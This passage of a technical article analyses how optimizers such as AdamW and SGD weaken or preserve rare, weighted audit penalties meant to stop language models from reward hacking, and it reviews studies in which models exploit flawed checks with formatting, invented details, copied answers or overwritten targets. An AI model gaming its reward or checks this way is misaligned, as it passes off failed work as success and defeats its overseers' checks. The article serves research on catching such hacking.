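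Gradient descent eventually fits the rare classes too, but more slowly than Adam. Rare classes explain only part of Adam's advantage over SGD. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the unbalanced image experiments with a more modern network and gradient clipping, and Adam's lead in training loss shrank from 0.183 to 0.012. On human DNA, Adam still led by 0.127, even though the vocabulary has only five tokens and they occur with nearly equal frequency.

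The gap between SGD and Adam also depends on batch size. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens. With 1,024 sequences per batch, SGD did worse than Adam on every frequency group, especially rare tokens. With 64, it roughly matched Adam, including on rare tokens. The distribution of token frequencies matters too. According to *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025), sign descent scales better than gradient descent with vocabulary size if frequencies follow the 1/k law, but worse if they fall off faster.

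### Why √p can be a gain or a loss

The cases of rare words and rare audits conflict because they differ in whether the gradient has already been scaled up. Suppose a parameter receives a gradient G with probability p and zero otherwise. As calculated earlier, its average speed is α·p·G under SGD and α·√p under Adam with a long memory. The table compares an unscaled gradient with one that the program has divided by p.

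| | G | SGD | Adam | SGD at p = 1% | Adam at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 1 | p·α | √p·α | 0.01α | 0.1α |
| Weighted audit | 1/p | α | √p·α | α | 0.1α |

Adam moves the parameter equally fast in both rows because G cancels, so it partly corrects for rarity whether or not someone has already done so. For the rare word, Adam is ten times as fast as SGD. For the audit, the program has already multiplied the gradient by 100 to make up for its rarity, so SGD moves at full speed and Adam moves at a tenth of that speed.

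Kunstner and colleagues also tried to correct for rarity by multiplying the loss on each class by 1/p, where p is now the frequency of the class, and training with SGD. On some problems this didn't improve the original loss. Multiplying by 1/√p consistently did better than plain SGD. It makes the average gradient from each class proportional to p/√p = √p, the same dependence on frequency as Adam's update. Any reweighting of words changes the objective, so a moderate correction can be a sensible compromise, but with audits only the full factor of 1/p gives the objective the developer wants.

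In this calculation, p is the chance that a step contains the signal, so it rises with batch size. If every step uses the full dataset, even the rarest word contributes a small gradient each time. Adam then takes full-sized steps on that word's weight, which is why Adam's advantage in the barcode experiment was so large.

### When the memory is shorter than the gaps

Adam's average speed is α√p only if v averages over many occurrences. If v's memory is much shorter than the gaps between occurrences, v decays almost to zero before the next gradient arrives, and every occurrence moves the parameter by about the same distance. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, that distance is 5.8α, as found earlier for an isolated spike. For p = 0.1%, the average speed is then about 0.006α, compared with 0.032α for a long memory. Even the short-memory speed is faster than SGD's 0.001α.

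Moving a parameter equally far for every rare gradient is a problem when some gradients matter more than others. An audit that uncovers a serious hack moves the parameter no further than one that finds a minor fault, even if its penalty is ten times as large. Equal movement also cancels the weights that compensate for different audit probabilities. If a program audits suspicious outputs with probability 1% and all others with probability 0.1%, it multiplies their corrections by 100 and 1,000 respectively. But each audit still produces about the same movement, so a hack among the other outputs has only about a tenth of the influence it should have relative to one among the suspicious outputs. A long memory in v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, largely avoids this because both kinds of audit then share nearly the same v.

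A rare word's parameter receives no opposing gradient between occurrences, so Adam can't move it in the wrong direction when the average gradient is correct.

### Weight decay between occurrences

AdamW's weight decay does act between occurrences, because it shrinks each weight by a fraction α·λ on every step. If the rare gradients always push the same way and the memory is long, the push and the decay balance when the weight reaches a size of

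√p / λ

With λ = 0.1, the weight's limit is 10 for a signal on every step, 1 for an audit probability p of 1%, and 0.1 for p = 0.01%. Changing the learning rate doesn't raise the limit, because the learning rate cancels. Multiplying an audit's gradient by 1/p doesn't raise it either, because Adam's normalization removes the factor. Under SGD with the same kind of decay, that multiplication could bring the weight to 10 at any audit probability.

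The extreme case of a rare word is a token that never appears in training. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that 251 tokens in the language model OLMoE had input embeddings that had shrunk almost to zero, nearly all to a length of about 3 × 10⁻¹². An input embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when the model reads it. None of the 251 tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data, while every token that did appear had an embedding of ordinary size. The shrinkage matches what AdamW's weight decay alone would produce over the whole run.

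In a survey of 291 repositories of published models, some tokens that ordinary text can produce had near-zero embeddings in 67 of the 190 models with separate input and output embeddings. None of the 101 models that use one table for both had such tokens, because the output side of a shared table receives a gradient on every step.

Weight decay can also hurt tokens that do appear. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained language models on movie reviews with AdamW. Raising the decay coefficient λ from 0 to 1 increased the ordinary training loss from 0.051 to 0.068. The loss averaged over distinct tokens, which weights rare and common tokens equally, rose from 0.066 to 0.163. At the more usual λ of 0.1, it was only 0.070.

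Weight decay takes many steps to shrink a weight noticeably. With OLMoE's peak learning rate of 0.0004 and λ = 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient takes about 17,000 steps to halve. It loses only about 0.3% over 80 updates, so this is a problem for long runs with very rare audits.

### Rare tokens in the output layer

An input embedding has a gradient of zero whenever its token is absent, but in the output layer, each step without the token pushes its probability down slightly and each appearance pushes it up strongly. This pattern matches the running example with the signs reversed, and *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that it has the same consequence.

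Kar calculates where RMSProp settles for a token that appears at regular intervals. If the interval equals the memory length, the model assigns the token a probability of 77% of its true frequency. This falls to 22% at five memory lengths and 3% at ten. When the gaps were long, the bias was larger with random intervals than with regular ones.

Kar also trained a small language model on artificial text with known probabilities. The table shows the probability of rare tokens relative to their frequency in the training data, as a geometric mean.

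| Optimizer | Probability given to rare tokens | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 80% | 3.467 |
| Adam, β2 = 0.999 | 94% | 3.537 |
| Adam, β2 = 0.95 | 7% | 3.603 |

SGD falls short on rare words because its training is incomplete, though the point it converges toward is correct. So Adam can learn rare words sooner than SGD and still converge to probabilities that are too low. Kar notes that with millions of tokens per batch, as in pretraining, only extremely rare tokens have this problem. Many more tokens have it in fine-tuning with small batches and β2 = 0.95.

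Fine-tuning has a related problem with tokens that the new data doesn't contain. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, point out that such a token's output weights get a tiny gradient in a consistent direction, which Adam enlarges into full-sized steps. They adapted language models to Korean text and measured how much the models forgot. Freezing the output weights with the smallest v prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of six settings, without impairing the learning of Korean. Raising ε for the output layer alone, which shrinks these steps, prevented 39% to 68% in seven of eight settings. Adam enlarges the flawed reward's gradients in the same way when v has decayed between audits.

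### Rare facts that share parameters

Rare and common facts share weights in the middle layers of a language model. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared how well optimizers learned facts about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. All the optimizers learned the facts about people who appeared often. Adam did better than SGD on people who appeared rarely, and Muon did clearly better than Adam. Muon breaks the averaged gradient of a weight matrix into perpendicular directions and gives each direction the same size, whereas Adam rescales the update to each weight separately.

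They explain the difference with a one-layer model, using sign descent in place of Adam. If each fact has its own weights, sign descent learns common and rare facts evenly. If the facts overlap, it can learn one almost perfectly while the chance of answering another correctly stays close to zero. Muon learns evenly in both cases. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, add that sign descent could match Muon only by knowing how the model represents each task, which nobody does in practice.

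Muon isn't an obvious solution for audits, though. It discards the size of each direction, so it would also discard much of the 1/p factor. Neither group tested gradients scaled up to compensate for rarity.

### Does an audited behavior have its own parameters?

An audited behavior resembles a rare word if the parameters behind it get almost no gradient between audits. This is plausible when the behavior doesn't affect the score from the cheap check, or when the developer trains a separate add-on module only on audited outputs. It can also happen once a model hacks the cheap check on every attempt. All responses in a group then get the same reward, so their advantages are zero until an audit lowers the reward for one of them.

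However, while the model is still learning a hack, the easy reward usually affects the same parameters as the audits, as in the running example. Han and colleagues' experiments also suggest that new behavior mostly uses shared weights. Freezing some of the weights in the middle layers reduced what the models learned by 9% to 41%, whereas freezing the output weights did not reduce it. But the experiments were on languages, not hacks, so they are only indirect evidence.

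Even slight sharing can cause trouble. Suppose that in the running example, with β1 = 0, the frequent reward's gradient shrinks from −1 to −0.1 while the audits still contribute +2 on average. With β2 = 0.999, θ falls by about 0.09α per step, close to the √p speed of 0.1α. With β2 = 0.95, θ rises by about 0.09α per step, even though the audits outweigh the frequent reward 20 to 1. This happens because v decays so far in the long gaps between audits that Adam enlarges the small gradient to nearly a full step.

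Noise from other tasks can prevent this. If the parameter also receives random gradients of +1 or −1 that average zero, v stays near 1 or above, and with β2 = 0.95 θ falls by about 0.01α per step. A parameter that many tasks use may therefore be safer than one used almost only for the hack. To tell which case applies, a developer can record the gradients on unaudited steps separately and compare each parameter's average gradient with the typical size of its gradients.

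## Reinforcement learning of language models with AdamW and with plain gradient descent

How much Adam weakens an audit depends on the rest of the gradient, including its noise and its size relative to ε. Researchers have measured both in ordinary reinforcement learning, and they have also tried the simplest way around the problem, training with SGD.

### Large negative advantages

In an early study of simulated robots, *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on eight control tasks and found that the gradients became more heavy-tailed as training went on. On the first update after collecting new data, the extreme values came only from the advantages, and dividing each gradient by its advantage removed the heavy tail. Most of the outliers were negative advantages, which appeared partly because the network that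 predicts rewards was too optimistic about bad actions.

PPO reuses each batch for several updates, and the later updates had a second source of extreme values, the ratio of an action's current probability to its probability when the agent took it. PPO multiplies each advantage by this ratio, and the ratios spread out as the agent changes. PPO's usual clipping mostly removed the extreme ratios but did not limit the advantages. When Garg and colleagues also clipped the negative advantages, performance improved on five of the eight tasks.

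Ordinary GRPO has no reward-predicting network. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the program only subtracts the group's mean, every advantage lies between −1 and 1. Weighted audits reintroduce large negative advantages, but this time they contain reliable information, so clipping them would be a mistake. It would also be a mistake to use the robust average that Garg and colleagues proposed, which splits a batch into blocks and takes a kind of median of the block averages. With eight responses per block and an audit probability of 1%, only about 8% of blocks contain an audit, so the audits would barely affect the median.

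### SGD against AdamW

SGD has a reputation for training transformers, the networks behind most language models, poorly. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds in reinforcement learning. They trained three models with GRPO on 35,000 math problems for about 270 steps, using 256 problems per step and four responses per problem. The table shows the average score on six math and science tests under two limits on answer length.

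| Model and answer limit in tokens | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 3,000 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8,000 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3,000 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8,000 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8,000 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

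SGD beat AdamW in five of the six rows, but some of the leads are tiny. Two of the six tests have only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer on either raises the average by 0.6 points. The lead was larger on programming problems, where the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 50.5% on its first attempt after training with SGD and 41.8% after training with AdamW. In a longer, 500-step run on puzzles that got harder as the model improved, SGD trailed AdamW by 0.6 and 1.5 points.

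Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that neither momentum nor adaptive learning rates consistently help. The table supports the claim about momentum better than the claim about adaptive learning rates. RMSProp, which is roughly AdamW without momentum, beat AdamW in all six rows and had the highest score of any optimizer in four. Its average score was 48.7, compared with 48.4 for SGD, so dropping the division by √v lowered the average by only 0.3 points here. This is good news for audits, because the division weakens them.

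The comparison may be a little unfair to AdamW, because Mukherjee and colleagues always ran it at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. They tried five rates for SGD on one model, and reported the best of three for SGD with momentum and the best of two for RMSProp. The learning rate can matter more than the choice of optimizer. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, trained language models to do household tasks in a text-based simulation. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, Muon raised the success rate late in training from 29% to 55%, but its updates were 3.5 times as large as AdamW's. The gain in late success disappeared when the updates were the same size. With a 3-billion-parameter model, AdamW nearly matched Muon when its learning rate was tripled to 3 × 10⁻⁶. There isn't much room above that rate, since AdamW lost almost all its success at 5 ×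 10⁻⁶ on the smaller model.

### How few parameters change

In *Do We Need Adam?*, SGD changed fewer than 0.02% of the parameters in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, while AdamW changed about 9%. SGD changed 0.06% of the parameters in the smaller Qwen model and 0.16% in the 500-step run.

These percentages depend on the threshold for counting a parameter as changed, which Mukherjee and colleagues set at 10⁻⁵. At their learning rate, AdamW moves a parameter by up to about 10⁻⁶ per step, so a parameter can cross the threshold in about ten steps. With SGD's learning rate of 0.1, a parameter needs an average gradient of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ over the whole run to cross it. Most gradients in their programming run were around 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ in size and probably kept changing sign, so few parameters crossed the threshold. SGD still moved the others, but by less than 10⁻⁵.

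Rounding also hides small changes, because training programs typically keep a 32-bit copy of each parameter but generate responses with a 16-bit copy. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) lists this rounding as one reason why about 99% of parameters look unchanged in reinforcement learning. Near 0.01, the common 16-bit format has gaps of about 0.00006, or about 60 full AdamW steps of one learning rate each. An isolated audit moves a parameter by at most 5.8 learning rates when β2 = 0.95, so it would change only about one in ten such parameters in the 16-bit copy. The 32-bit copy still accumulates the changes that rounding hides.

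### Noise can protect the direction

Mukherjee and colleagues had expected SGD to do well because of two measurements at step 50 of training. One was the standard deviation of √v across parameters, which was 22 times smaller in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. They took this as a sign that parameters hardly need separate learning rates. But if every gradient were 22 times smaller, the standard deviation would be too, and Adam would take exactly the same steps. The need for separate rates depends on the ratio of √v between parameters, and in their own data AdamW's effective learning rates ranged from about 0.1 to 100. The scores are much better evidence than this measurement that SGD does well.

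The other measurement was the cosine between the new gradient and the momentum from earlier steps, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was 0.997 in fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the low value to the changing objective, since the model generates new data as it learns. Noise in the gradients would also lower the cosine. If each gradient is a fixed average plus independent noise and β1 = 0.9, a cosine of 0.01 means the noise is about 20 times as large as the average.

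That much noise would make audits more effective, because it keeps v from decaying between them. In the running example with β2 = 0.95 and no momentum, θ rises by an average of 0.28α per step. If every gradient also contains random noise of +20 or −20, θ hardly moves on average, and with still more noise it falls, as it should. The running example may therefore exaggerate the danger for a typical parameter. But the cosine describes 430 million parameters together at one moment, and the few that control a hack could have much steadier gradients.

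### Using SGD with audits

Neither experiment tested how an optimizer handles rare, heavily weighted rewards like those from audits. A fixed rule scored every response, and no reward was weighted by 1/p. Mukherjee and colleagues call the training signal sparse because each response gets only one score, whereas fine-tuning has a target for every token. The household tasks were sparse in a similar sense, with a reward for success only at the end of each attempt.

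They do make SGD, the optimizer that preserves the average, a realistic option for audited training, but its steps may be too long. In the learning-rate sweep, SGD worked at 0.1 and 1 but crashed at 10. If an audited step has a gradient 199 times the usual size, at a rate of 0.1 it moves the model as far as an ordinary gradient would at a rate of about 20. One such step is less dangerous than a whole run of them, but it's well outside the range that worked.

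Large batches reduce this problem. The math runs use 1,024 responses per step, so audits become rare only when their probability is closer to 0.01%, when about one step in ten includes an audit.

### Multiplying every reward by a constant

Developers might hope to strengthen a weak training signal by increasing the rewards. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under AdamW this can have no effect at all. Their proof covers GRPO and similar methods when the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. Suppose the program multiplies every reward by a positive number φ. The mean is also multiplied by φ, and so are the advantages and the gradient:

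```
gradient:        φ·g
first moment:    φ·m
second moment:   φ²·v
step:            α·φ·m̂ / (φ·√v̂ + ε)  =  α·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε/φ)
```

φ appears only in the last term, so multiplying the rewards by φ is the same as dividing ε by φ. If ε is negligible, the step doesn't change. AdamW's weight decay doesn't involve the rewards, so it doesn't change either. The model then has the same parameters as it would have without the scaling, so with the same random choices it generates the same responses, and the same argument applies to the next step.

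The result holds only if the loss has no other term. Many programs add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, and larger rewards make this penalty relatively weaker. The runs in *Do We Need Adam?* included a small KL penalty. Clipping the gradient at a fixed length also breaks the invariance, because larger rewards make the gradient exceed the limit at more steps.

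Fontana and colleagues point out that changing rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to 0, 50 and 100 makes no difference, but changing them to 0, 49 and 100 does. Weighting audits is like the second change because it increases only the audit corrections. In the running example, multiplying all rewards by 10 gives gradients of −10 and +1,990, and Adam's steps stay the same. Multiplying only the audit corrections by 10 gives gradients of −1 and +1,999. With a very long memory, Adam then lowers θ by 0.095α per step instead of 0.050α. SGD's decrease per step would rise from α to 19α. Adam's can't exceed √p·α, or 0.1α, however large the corrections get.

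GRPO's optional division by the group's standard deviation can remove the effect of a penalty's size within a group. Suppose eight responses all pass the routine check with a reward of 1, and an audit with probability p = 0.01 lowers one of them to −199. After the division, the audited response has an advantage of −2.65 and the others have +0.38. At p = 0.0001, its reward would be −19,999, but the advantages would be the same. Developers who use weighted audits should therefore turn this division off.

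### The choice of ε

The derivation shows why ε matters so much when gradients are tiny. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company MiniMax on a reasoning model, describes gradients ranging from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, with most below 10⁻¹⁴. Gradients at neighboring steps were only weakly correlated, as in the Qwen model. MiniMax found that AdamW could fail to converge with a popular training library's defaults, β2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, so it used β2 = 0.95 and ε = 10⁻¹⁵.

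If ε is 10⁻⁸, the default, a parameter whose gradients are around 10⁻¹⁴ moves by about a millionth of α per step. With ε = 10⁻¹⁵, its step can be about 0.9α. The default therefore kept most of the model nearly fixed. However, MiniMax changed both settings, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from ε.

When ε is far above √v, an audit keeps its full weight, as under SGD with a learning rate of α/ε, but the parameter may barely move. An audit gradient of 2 × 10⁻¹² would move it by only 0.0002α in total. MiniMax's settings let the parameter move but also bring back Adam's distortion, with a memory of only 20 steps, which is a fifth of the break-even length in the running example.

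The Qwen gradients were much larger, around 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, and a larger ε looks promising there. With the ε of 10⁻⁵ common in reinforcement learning programs and AdamW's learning rate of 10⁻⁶, α/ε is 0.1, which is also the learning rate that worked for SGD. A developer could set β1 = 0 and ε = 10⁻⁵ to get something close to that SGD without changing the optimizer. A very large audit gradient would still raise √v above ε and get a shorter step, which limits the danger of a crash. This combination is untested, and it would not help a model with gradients as small as MiniMax-M1's.

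### Steps with no gradient

In GRPO, a prompt contributes nothing to the gradient if all its responses get the same reward. If this happens for every prompt in the batch and there is no KL penalty, the whole gradient is zero. With large batches, this is very rare until the model gets nearly every reward. If 99% of responses pass and each prompt has four responses, about half of all steps have zero gradient with 16 prompts per step, but only about one in 30,000 with 256.

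Adam keeps moving a parameter even when its gradient is zero. On each such step, the first moment is multiplied by β1 and √v by √β2, so the parameter moves in its old direction by β1/√β2 times the previous step, or 92% of it with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95. This movement soon fades, but v keeps decaying while the gradient is zero. After 50 zero-gradient steps, the next gradient of ordinary size moves the parameter almost three times as far as it would have without the gap. After a very long gap, the factor is 4.5, or 32 with β2 = 0.999. If the loss includes a KL penalty, the gradient isn't quite zero, and Adam may enlarge the penalty's tiny gradient into full-sized steps.

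Adam's memory of past audits also fades during steps with no gradient. If half the steps in the running example had no gradient, audits would come 200 steps apart on average. The break-even memory would double to 200 steps, even though audits would be as frequent as before relative to the flawed reward's gradients. The easiest remedy is to skip the optimizer's update when the gradient is zero, which leaves m and v unchanged.

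Another remedy is dynamic sampling, which MiniMax used. It discards prompts whose responses all got the same reward and samples others until the batch is full. Any audits should run before this filter. Otherwise, the filter discards prompts on which every response exploits the check, and those responses are never audited.

### Momentum and the limits on each update

Methods such as PPO and GRPO often make several updates with the same batch. To stop the model from changing too much, they compute the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. Once this ratio passes a limit (often 0.8 or 1.2) in the direction the advantage favors, the token's gradient becomes zero.

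Fontana and colleagues prove that momentum carries the model past these limits. When the gradient vanishes, Adam keeps updating the weights, as it does on an empty step. With β2 = 0.95, the fifth step after the gradient vanishes is still 66% as long as the last one before it. If the gradient stayed at zero, the later steps would add up to 12 times that last step. SGD with momentum overshoots slightly less, and its fifth step is 59% as long as the last one before the gradient vanishes. New data usually arrives before all of this movement has happened. Since GRPO also works with one update per batch, where the limits never apply, Fontana and colleagues suggest dropping them.

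These limits can remove the gradient from rare tokens. MiniMax noticed that words such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark a turn in the model's reasoning, had low probabilities at first. Their ratios rose quickly, so they lost their gradient after the first of 16 updates on each batch. MiniMax's alternative method caps how strongly the ratio can weight a token but never sets the gradient to zero. It matched an earlier method's results in half as many training steps.

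An audit that penalizes a response has the same problem in the other direction. The penalty lowers the probabilities of the response's tokens, and once a token's ratio falls below 0.8, it gets no further gradient from that batch, whether the penalty was 2 or 200. Only the first update applies the penalty at full weight. Momentum partly compensates by continuing to apply the audit's first gradient. Making one update per batch avoids the problem.

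### Resetting the optimizer

Old values of m and v may be misleading because the objective changes with each new batch. Adam-Rel, a method Ellis and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps both and resets only Adam's step counter. With PPO agents on 55 Atari games, it beat ordinary Adam on 33. At the 75th percentile of scores, it reached 338% of human performance, compared with 220% for Adam. Resetting m and v as well made PPO significantly worse.

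Some developers of language models have since chosen instead to discard the optimizer's accumulated state during training. *GLM-5* (2026) describes resetting the optimizer each time the training program sends new parameters to the system that generates responses, because it considers the new model a different optimization problem. Following this example, the developers of ZAYA1-8B trained it with Muon and carried no momentum from one batch to the next. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls this a practical choice for stability and memory, and says it has yet to be compared with ordinary Muon, AdamW and SGD. So it remains unclear whether the Atari result holds for language models.

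If audits are rare, a full reset of Adam is risky because it repeats the initial rise in θ. In the running example with β2 = 0.999, Adam needs more than 2,000 steps to undo that rise, so resetting more often than that would make θ rise over the whole run. Adam-Rel avoids this problem. Resetting the counter multiplies the next steps by a factor that depends only on the time since the reset. With the default settings, the factor is about 0.32 on the first step and stays near 0.15 from about the eighth to the sixteenth. It is the same for every gradient, so if audits are equally likely at every step, it doesn't change their weight relative to the flawed reward.

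## Training runs with randomly audited rewards

In September and October 2026, three research groups reported training language models with random audits. Two of them found that noisier audits produced worse models even when the average penalty or gradient stayed the same. Adam is a plausible cause, because gradient noise changes its steps, but noise can also do harm without Adam. The numbers of audits and the optimizer settings show which of Adam's problems could have occurred in these runs.

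### Rare severe fines and frequent mild ones

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to answer general requests. A small reward model scored its responses, and the model learned to exploit this flawed score with formatting and invented details. The trusted check was the average score from two larger reward models. The program audited each response with probability p and set the reward as follows:

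```
not audited:  flawed score
audited:      trusted score − F · max(0, excess − tolerance)
```

The excess is the flawed score minus the trusted score. The tolerance is the level that only 10% of responses exceeded before reinforcement learning began, and F sets the size of the fine. The researchers kept the expected fine constant by holding p·F at 1, and trained for 600 steps with three random seeds per setting. They measured how often two judge models preferred the trained model's response to one from the model before reinforcement learning.

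| Audit probability | F | Win rate | Share of the gain in flawed score without a matching gain in trusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 0.666 | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 11% |
| 5%, no fines | 0 | 0.680 | 37% |

The win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in p, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.065. Nearly all of the rise came between p = 2% and p = 5%. Rare severe audits barely improved the win rate, although they halved the share of the gain that came from exploiting the flawed score.

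The researchers attribute part of this to noise. The lowest advantage was −28.7 at p = 2%, compared with −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits, so a few fined responses dominated each update. A fine also raised the advantages of the other seven responses to the same prompt, whether they were good or bad, because the program compared each response with the average of the others. An advantage of −28.7 for one response adds about 4.1 to each of the other advantages.

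However, the expected reward isn't quite the same in all these runs, because an audit also replaces the flawed score with the trusted one. Averaging over the audits gives

```
excess below the tolerance:  trusted score + (1 − p) · excess
excess above the tolerance:  trusted score + tolerance − p · excess
```

Above the tolerance, each additional unit of excess lowers the model's expected reward by 0.02 at p = 2% and by 0.2 at p = 20%. Below the tolerance, each additional unit raises it by 0.98 at p = 2% and by 0.80 at p = 20%. Frequent audits therefore make the objective slightly better as well as less noisy.

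The researchers ran 5% audits without fines, which raised the win rate by only 0.014. They concluded that the fines mattered more than the extra trusted scores. That seems right at 5%, where adding the fines raised the win rate by another 0.029. At 20%, the trusted score has four times as much weight, and they had no runs without fines at that rate. The study therefore shows that frequent audits work better, but not how much of the benefit comes from lower noise.

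### The same average gradient with more noise

Li and colleagues came closer to isolating the noise. Their Lemma 1 identifies the features of an audit scheme that affect the average gradient. Suppose that hack i passes the cheap check and earns a, that the program audits it with probability pᵢ, and that it receives cᵢ if an audit catches it. Suppose also that the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. For a given model and batch of responses, the average gradient then depends on the audit scheme only through the products

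pᵢ · (cᵢ − a)

The proof starts from the hack's average reward, a + pᵢ·(cᵢ − a), which depends on pᵢ and cᵢ only through the product pᵢ·(cᵢ − a). Subtracting the group mean and multiplying by the responses' fixed score vectors are both linear, so the average gradient depends only on the average rewards. Because the audits don't have to be independent, auditing whole groups instead of single responses changes the noise but not the average gradient, as long as each response has the same chance of an audit. The earlier result for inverse-probability weighting is a special case, in which the product is c − a at any audit probability.

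Li and colleagues warn that, with adaptive optimizers or gradient clipping, two schemes with the same average gradient can move the parameters differently on average.

The main comparison used a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on the number task, in which the model hacks the test by overwriting the target number. At the start, about a quarter of its responses were hacks. The run with inverse-probability weighting audited 28% of passing responses at random. The alternative, called the low-pass rule here, was allowed the same number of audits but applied them to whole groups, starting with those in which the fewest responses passed. A hack that it caught received −0.8 without weighting.

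The low-pass rule is biased because it excludes hacks in groups where many responses pass, though those hacks matter less. If a hack is the only one of eight responses to pass, its advantage is about 2.5 after division by the group's standard deviation. If seven pass, its advantage is about 0.35.

Li and colleagues also tested an unbiased scheme that audits whole groups at random. It computes how a full audit would change the group's advantages, then divides that change by the audit probability. The table shows results from three seeds per scheme, with accuracy measured on 1,000 new problems.

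| Scheme | Audits per run | Hacks in the last 10 steps | Accuracy compared with the low-pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass rule | about 1,400 | under 1% | – |
| Inverse-probability weighting | about 1,300 | under 1% | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower |
| Random groups, weighted | about 1,400 | 0.35% to 2.19% | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower |
| Full audit | about 5,000 | under 2% | from 2.1 points higher to 2.2 lower |

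All four schemes reduced hacking, but the two weighted ones also lowered accuracy. Weighted random groups and the full audit have the same average gradient on any given batch, yet in runs with the same seed, the weighted groups ended 7.8 to 11.5 points lower. The full audit did about as well as the low-pass rule, so the drop comes from the randomness of the weighted scheme's gradient estimate rather than from the gradient it estimates.

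Auditing groups at random makes the advantages vary widely. In a group with four hacks and four failed answers, a full audit gives each hack an advantage of −0.94 and each failure +0.94. With weighted random audits of whole groups, the group goes unaudited 72% of the time, and each hack gets +0.94 and each failure −0.94. The other 28% of the time, each hack gets about −5.7 and each failure about +5.7. The average is correct, but an audit also strongly reinforces four wrong answers.

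In another run, groups with fewer passing responses were more likely to be audited, while the average gradient and the expected number of audits stayed the same. Accuracy was 6.8 points higher than with equal audit probabilities. So how audits are distributed can matter a lot even if the gradient estimate remains unbiased. Li and colleagues say they have not identified which part of the randomness causes the harm.

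Neither unfinished answers nor a difference in how advantages were scaled explains the loss. Inverse-probability weighting left 3.3% to 13.9% of answers unfinished at the length limit, compared with 0.2% to 1.6% for the low-pass rule, but doubling the limit made only 9 of 1,779 unfinished answers correct. The low-pass runs also divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, which Lemma 1 rules out, while the weighted runs did not. Removing this division made the low-pass rule about 2 points more accurate in both seeds tested, which widened its lead over weighting.

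The division does matter for weighted audits. Li and colleagues tested inverse-probability weighting and found that 19.06% of late responses were hacks with the division and 0.82% without it. This agrees with the earlier point that the division removes most of a large penalty.

On programming problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, weighted random groups showed no detectable loss of accuracy compared with the low-pass rule. This is weak evidence that noise is harmless on those problems, because accuracy hardly changed even when hacking was widespread.

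### A correction outside Adam's averages

Moya and colleagues also trained a model with AdamW, but they kept the audit corrections out of m and v. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The basic check covered only the last two digits of the answer, and each prompt included a wrong answer with the right last two digits, which the model could copy. After 20 rounds without audits, 99.4% of the answers passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

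The results were much better with audits, even though each round had only 16 responses. The share of correct answers rose from 30.5% before reinforcement learning to 97.2% when the program audited every passing response, 93.9% when it audited half, and 95.2% when it audited a quarter. Auditing a quarter took 72 audits per run on average, compared with 293 for auditing every passing response.

The correction starts from their weighted estimate of the direction that makes hacks more likely. The program then removes the part of this direction that would change the overall pass rate. The parameters move by

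AdamW's step − b · (direction / length of the direction)

where b is at least the length of AdamW's step. The audit probability multiplies the whole direction by the same factor, so dividing by the direction's length cancels it. The correction is equally long whether the weight is 1 or 4, and v has no effect on it except through the length of AdamW's step. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few audits can stop a hack, but it doesn't test how AdamW handles large weighted rewards.

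The fixed length would be a problem if audits were much rarer. When 39% of responses are hacks, as at the start of these runs, auditing a quarter of passing responses catches at least one hack in about 80% of rounds. Auditing 1% would catch one in about 6% of rounds. The correction in those rounds would be no longer than before, so it probably couldn't make up for the 94% of rounds in which no hack was caught. Sign descent fails in the running example for the same reason.

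The method also did badly in a larger test, Li and colleagues' number task, where the original rule ruined the model in a single step. They then adapted the rule to use AdamW's scaling when removing the part that affects the pass rate. In one run of each version, hacks still made up 64.8% of late responses with the removal, compared with 15.2% without it.

### Audits per update

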